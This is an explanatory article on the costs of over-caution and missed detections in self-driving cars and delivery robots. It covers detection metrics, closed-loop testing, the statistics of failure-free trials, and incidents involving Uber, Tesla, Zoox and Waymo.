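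For a car travelling at 8 metres per second, with a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this gives braking of 1.4 m/s². The score for a false alarm is the average braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. At a constant 1.4 m/s², a phantom that lasts half a second slows the car by 0.7 metres per second, and one that lasts five seconds slows it by 7 metres per second.

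A third score measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In one recording, BEVFusion missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 images in a row. The braking score reached its maximum of 10 m/s², an emergency stop, but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough.

Adding up each score shows what a system gains and loses. For cars in the nuScenes data, BEVFusion's phantoms added up to 4,723 m/s of needless braking, compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. But its missed cars added up to 9,766 m/s², compared with 8,247 m/s² for CenterPoint. Kaul and colleagues suggest comparing detectors at equal recall to remove the effect of the shared threshold, but they did not do this because it would require rebuilding all the object tracks at every threshold.

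The ranking can also change with the dataset. AB3DMOT caused more needless braking than CenterPoint on nuScenes but less than half as much on Argoverse 2.

The scores also overstate some errors because the recorded car never responds to them. The worst phantom had a score of 200 metres per second, far more speed than the car could have lost. A car that reacted would have slowed down and then needed less braking, but the recorded car drives on, so the formula keeps adding to the total. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding errors worth investigating, but say they can't replace closed-loop tests.

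### What closed-loop tests add

In a closed-loop test, an overly cautious robot can miss a deadline or fail to finish its route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight driving systems on recorded traffic and in a closed-loop simulator. SafeDrive had the best scores on recorded traffic for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but came fifth in the simulator. Across the eight systems, the score for progress along the route predicted the simulator results better (rank correlation 0.83) than the collision score did (0.45).

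Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's result on penalties for slow driving and running out of time. That explanation is doubtful because the version of the simulator score they used for this comparison leaves out the penalty for slow driving, and SafeDrive made more progress on recorded traffic than two of the four systems that beat it. The collision score may have predicted little because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100.

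*iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 saved versions of one driving network, those with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in simulation. This may be because recorded vehicles do not react to the car.

Combining closed-loop results into a single score can also hide timidity. The simulator's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle scores 60, while a car that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50.

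Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, report the different errors separately. Their method first looks at a low-resolution image and works out where an unseen object would change the planner's decision. It then examines only those places, and the objects behind the current decision, at higher resolution. They tested it on 155 simulated routes, with three runs on each:

| Images used | Missed braking events per run | Needless hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
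|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Medium resolution | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| High resolution | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Low, then high where it matters | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The method had the lowest figure in every column, which suggests that it became better at telling when caution was needed and did not just change its threshold for acting cautiously. On recorded drives, however, it had fewer cases of unnecessary braking than the high-resolution system but also missed slightly more of the events that required braking.

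### How many runs without a collision are enough?

The collision rates in that table come from very few collisions. With 465 runs per system, 0.4% is about two runs and 1.1% is about five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect record proves little after a small number of runs. If the true probability of a collision is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collision probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

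$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a robot fails in less than 5% of runs. If one run fails, the required number rises to 77. It grows rapidly as the robot's failure rate approaches the 5% limit.

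Comparing two robots is harder still. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one robot succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, yet there was an 11% probability that the second was better. A developer would need about 4,700 runs with each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

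These calculations assume independent runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that jobs within one run depend on what happened earlier, so researchers should treat the whole run as one observation or correct for the dependence. The 1,341 pre-collision moments in Ferzana's collision tests, for example, came from only 108 runs. The Starship robots' 4,000 crossings of the same junction in Tallinn were not independent tests either, because the billboard behind the lights may have been a danger only after dark.

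Some methods reduce the number of trials needed. A sequential test checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough. In one comparison described in *Physical AI*, this reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that combining real trials with matching simulations can reduce the number of real trials by up to a quarter, but doesn't reduce it at all if the real and simulated results are unrelated. Developers can also count near-misses or late braking, which occur more often than collisions, but they then need evidence that these events predict collisions.

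### A test protocol

A convincing test compares the retrained robot with simpler ways of being cautious:

1. Prepare two more versions of the original robot. One uses a lower detection threshold, and the other drives more slowly everywhere. The slower robot has the same purpose as the constant penalty in Kahn and colleagues' drone experiment.
2. Use separate runs to give the lower-threshold robot the same false-alarm rate as the retrained one, and the slower robot the same average speed. Then leave these settings alone.
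3. Test all four robots in closed loop on the same routes. Include many ordinary trips as well as emergencies.
4. Report collisions, needless stops, average speed and completed trips separately. Choose the number of runs, or the rule for stopping, in advance.
5. Repeat the test at night, in rain, in new places and with unfamiliar objects, without changing the settings. Report the false-alarm rates again, because they may no longer be equal.

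Suppose the first four steps gave these invented results for a delivery robot:

| Robot | Needless stops per km | Average speed | Completed trips | Collisions in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.5 m/s | 98% | 200 |
| Original, lower threshold | 3 | 1.3 m/s | 96% | 120 |
| Original, slower everywhere | 1 | 1.3 m/s | 98% | 130 |
| Retrained | 3 | 1.3 m/s | 96% | 60 |

The retrained robot had 140 fewer collisions than the original, but lowering the original's threshold would have prevented 80 of them without retraining. Only the other 60 are evidence of better judgement. In a test of just 100 trips per robot, the lower-threshold robot would have had about one collision and the retrained robot one or none, which is too small a difference to distinguish them.

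## What caution has cost in service

Crashes, recalls and complaints can show the problems that cautious behaviour by self-driving vehicles causes on the road. Companies rarely disclose their training objectives, so this evidence can't show whether a particular loss function or threshold produced the behaviour. Most of the public evidence concerns cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the regulator. In the best-documented case, a safeguard against false alarms delayed braking before a fatal crash.

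### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit her at 63 km/h and killed her. Uber's automated system was driving, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

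| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
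| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash, so a score that counted only undetected objects would have recorded no failure. But whenever her label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

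At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the system treated as an emergency. In emergencies it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the crash was unavoidable. The system was designed to brake fully only if that could prevent a crash, and otherwise to sound a warning and slow down gradually.

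Removing the delay would have helped little by itself. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. The system also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so immediate braking would have cut the impact speed only from 63 to about 55 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, immediate braking would have cut the speed to about 37 km/h and the impact energy to about a third of its actual value.

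NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, which will produce false alarms, but it criticised Uber's decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the safety driver as the main fallback. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

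Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed a false alarm.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but by then it was testing only at up to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its new software, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Earlier recognition makes emergency braking unnecessary, so it avoids the choice between braking late and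 braking for false alarms. However, Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

A car that brakes when nothing is in its way can also be dangerous, depending on how hard it brakes and what is behind it. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into about 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that the cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on.

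NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the inquiry into unexpected braking in June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's own records brought the total to about 25,900, excluding duplicates. The cars typically slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at motorway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions. It noted that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, that drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and that the following vehicle did not come close enough to collide.

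When a car slows suddenly, the risk of being hit from behind depends on the gap to the next car. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h slows by 32 km/h over three seconds. If the driver behind does not react during that time, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 61 metres and still has plenty of room, but one following half a second behind starts with 15 metres and has almost none left.

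NHTSA also cited the fall in complaints, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone, and Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Complaints are an imprecise measure of false alarms, because their number rose around news coverage and recalls, and owners may stop reporting a fault they have got used to. NHTSA also did not report in its summary whether the updated cars missed more real hazards, so it is unclear whether the updates made the cars better at recognising shadows or only less ready to brake. NHTSA said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists.

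### Hard braking in Zoox's robotaxis

Sudden braking had worse results at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which described two crashes in April 2024 involving test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

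NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) notes that both cars braked for a road user who was not ahead of them. It says the risk is greatest for people behind the car, who cannot reasonably anticipate such braking. Braking also leaves a motorcyclist approaching from behind less distance to stop or swerve.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on all 258 vehicles in March 2025, stating that it "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" in some situations. It had finished updating the software in November 2024. Zoox had argued that neither of the two faults was a defect, because the situations were rare, the harm was minor, and neither had recurred since April 2024.

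The Tesla and Zoox inquiries ended differently. Tesla's cars produced far more reports, but their false alarms led to no known collisions, while Zoox's contributed to four in a small fleet. Ranking the companies by a raw count of false alarms would have made Tesla look worse, much as ranking by that count put two of the detectors that Kaul and colleagues compared in the wrong order.

Zoox also had to correct errors of too little caution. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that had stopped or was barely moving could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis whose software might not detect or respond to heavy smoke near an emergency. There is no evidence that the braking fix caused either problem, but a company that monitored only needless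 braking would have missed both.

### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can also injure the people inside the car. The news site TechCrunch obtained US workplace-safety records on test drivers for the robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, accounted for eleven of these, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked for no known reason.

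Another Waymo test driver was injured and took 175 days off after a car braked hard for children in its path. The braking may well have been right, and it may have protected the children, but simple cost matrices would leave out the driver's injury because they assign zero cost to correct decisions. An earlier, gentler stop would have been better for everyone, if the car could have detected the children sooner.

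Zoox's test drivers described cars braking for debris that was not there, and sometimes stopping abruptly because the whole driving system had shut down. They told TechCrunch that hard braking was still causing injuries in July 2026, more than a year after the recall. The recall covered only particular situations, such as a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, so the drivers' account does not necessarily conflict with it. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Without the mileage for each year and the number of justified stops, outsiders can't tell whether the problem is getting better or worse.

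### A blackout and a queue for help

Some Waymo robotaxis added to congestion during a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025 because they stopped and waited too long for advice from staff. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, where Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but cars occasionally asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed.

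Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. In the meantime, tow-truck operators spent hours removing its cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The mayor said some of the cars had blocked emergency vehicles.

Even a small shortage of staff can cause long waits. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 300 requests will be waiting after an hour, and a car that then joins the queue will wait 15 minutes. The stationary cars can block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Smith warned that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

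The backlog may not be the full explanation. Several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with staff because mobile networks failed. Smith also raised that possibility, and suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog but does not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. In Chow's rule, the threshold depends on the cost of asking, which is low if a person answers within seconds but much higher if the car blocks a junction for 15 minutes. A threshold that suits a single car's request can therefore be wrong when a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could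 cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for police and fire crews.

### Who hits whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Each had caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
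| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user collided with a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

According to the article, when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. The main possible exception was a crash near a school in Santa Monica, where a car braked from 27 to 10 km/h before hitting a child. Waymo says a human driver could not have slowed as quickly, but the car may have been going too fast for a street full of children being dropped off.

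The 48 crashes from behind are weak evidence of excess caution. In 24 of them, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any car would have stopped. Two others may have followed phantom braking, but Waymo's reports aren't detailed enough to confirm this. The review also relies on Waymo's descriptions and leaves out needless stops that did not lead to a serious crash.

Crash rates give a better idea of whether cautious driving invites other cars to hit Waymos from behind. Waymo compares its injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

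| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Waymo's reduction is smallest, at 48%, for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. This can be explained without assuming that Waymos brake too readily. These crashes usually involve one vehicle in front and one behind, so an average car is in front about half the time. A car that never ran into anyone, but was struck from behind as often as average, would therefore have 50% fewer of them. Waymo's figure is close to that, so if its cars almost never hit others from behind, as the 78 crashes suggest, other drivers hit them about as often as they hit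 an ordinary car. Any extra crashes caused by needless braking are either too few to stand out in these totals or offset by gentler braking at other times.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the broader comparison. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' reports met that standard, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes did. They could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because those companies do not publish the necessary mileage.

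These results show that a cautious fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall, but they don't isolate the effect of caution, because Waymo's cars also have sensors on all sides and are never impaired by alcohol or fatigue.

### When staying still is dangerous

Understanding AI's review includes several crashes in which the danger came from where a car stopped or how long it stayed there. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not approved for motorways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but after more than two minutes, an SUV trying to go round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

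The car had detected that it was outside the area where it could drive, and stopped. Stopping would probably have been harmless on a quiet street, but on a motorway it might have been safer to continue slowly to the next exit, even though Waymo had not approved the car for such roads. A passenger in Miami described a similar case in March 2026, when a Waymo reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a motorway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

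Smith argues that a vehicle has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not. He would therefore put it in a lower category of automation that still depends on a person to take over. Under that definition, a company could not count every stop as a successful fallback.

After a collision, even a small movement can be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in 2023, another driver's car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over. Two years later in Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

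A rule to stay put would have prevented the woman from being dragged but kept the teenager trapped. To choose correctly, the car has to detect where the injured person is, which may be hard when someone is under the body or against a wheel. Zoox uses a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff to take a closer look. A person can then decide whether the car should move, if someone is available and the cameras show enough.

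### Exploiting caution and reducing it

A car that stops too easily also gives other people a way to disable it. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested three planners from two open-source driving systems and found nine flaws that could make a car behave too cautiously, including seven that could make it stop permanently. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road were enough to keep a car waiting on an empty street. Better detection would not fix these flaws, because the car would stop even if its perception model identified every object correctly. The study did not test commercial robotaxis.

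Waymo seems to have made its cars less cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the cars, once known for extreme caution, had begun driving more assertively in San Francisco. One driver saw two of them change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes.

More assertive driving could reduce delays and surprise other drivers less, but it could also leave less margin for perception errors. The published totals show no obvious loss of safety so far. Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes was 82% both up to the end of 2025 and up to June 2026. But these figures include the earlier, more cautious years, so a modest recent increase in the crash rate might not show in them.
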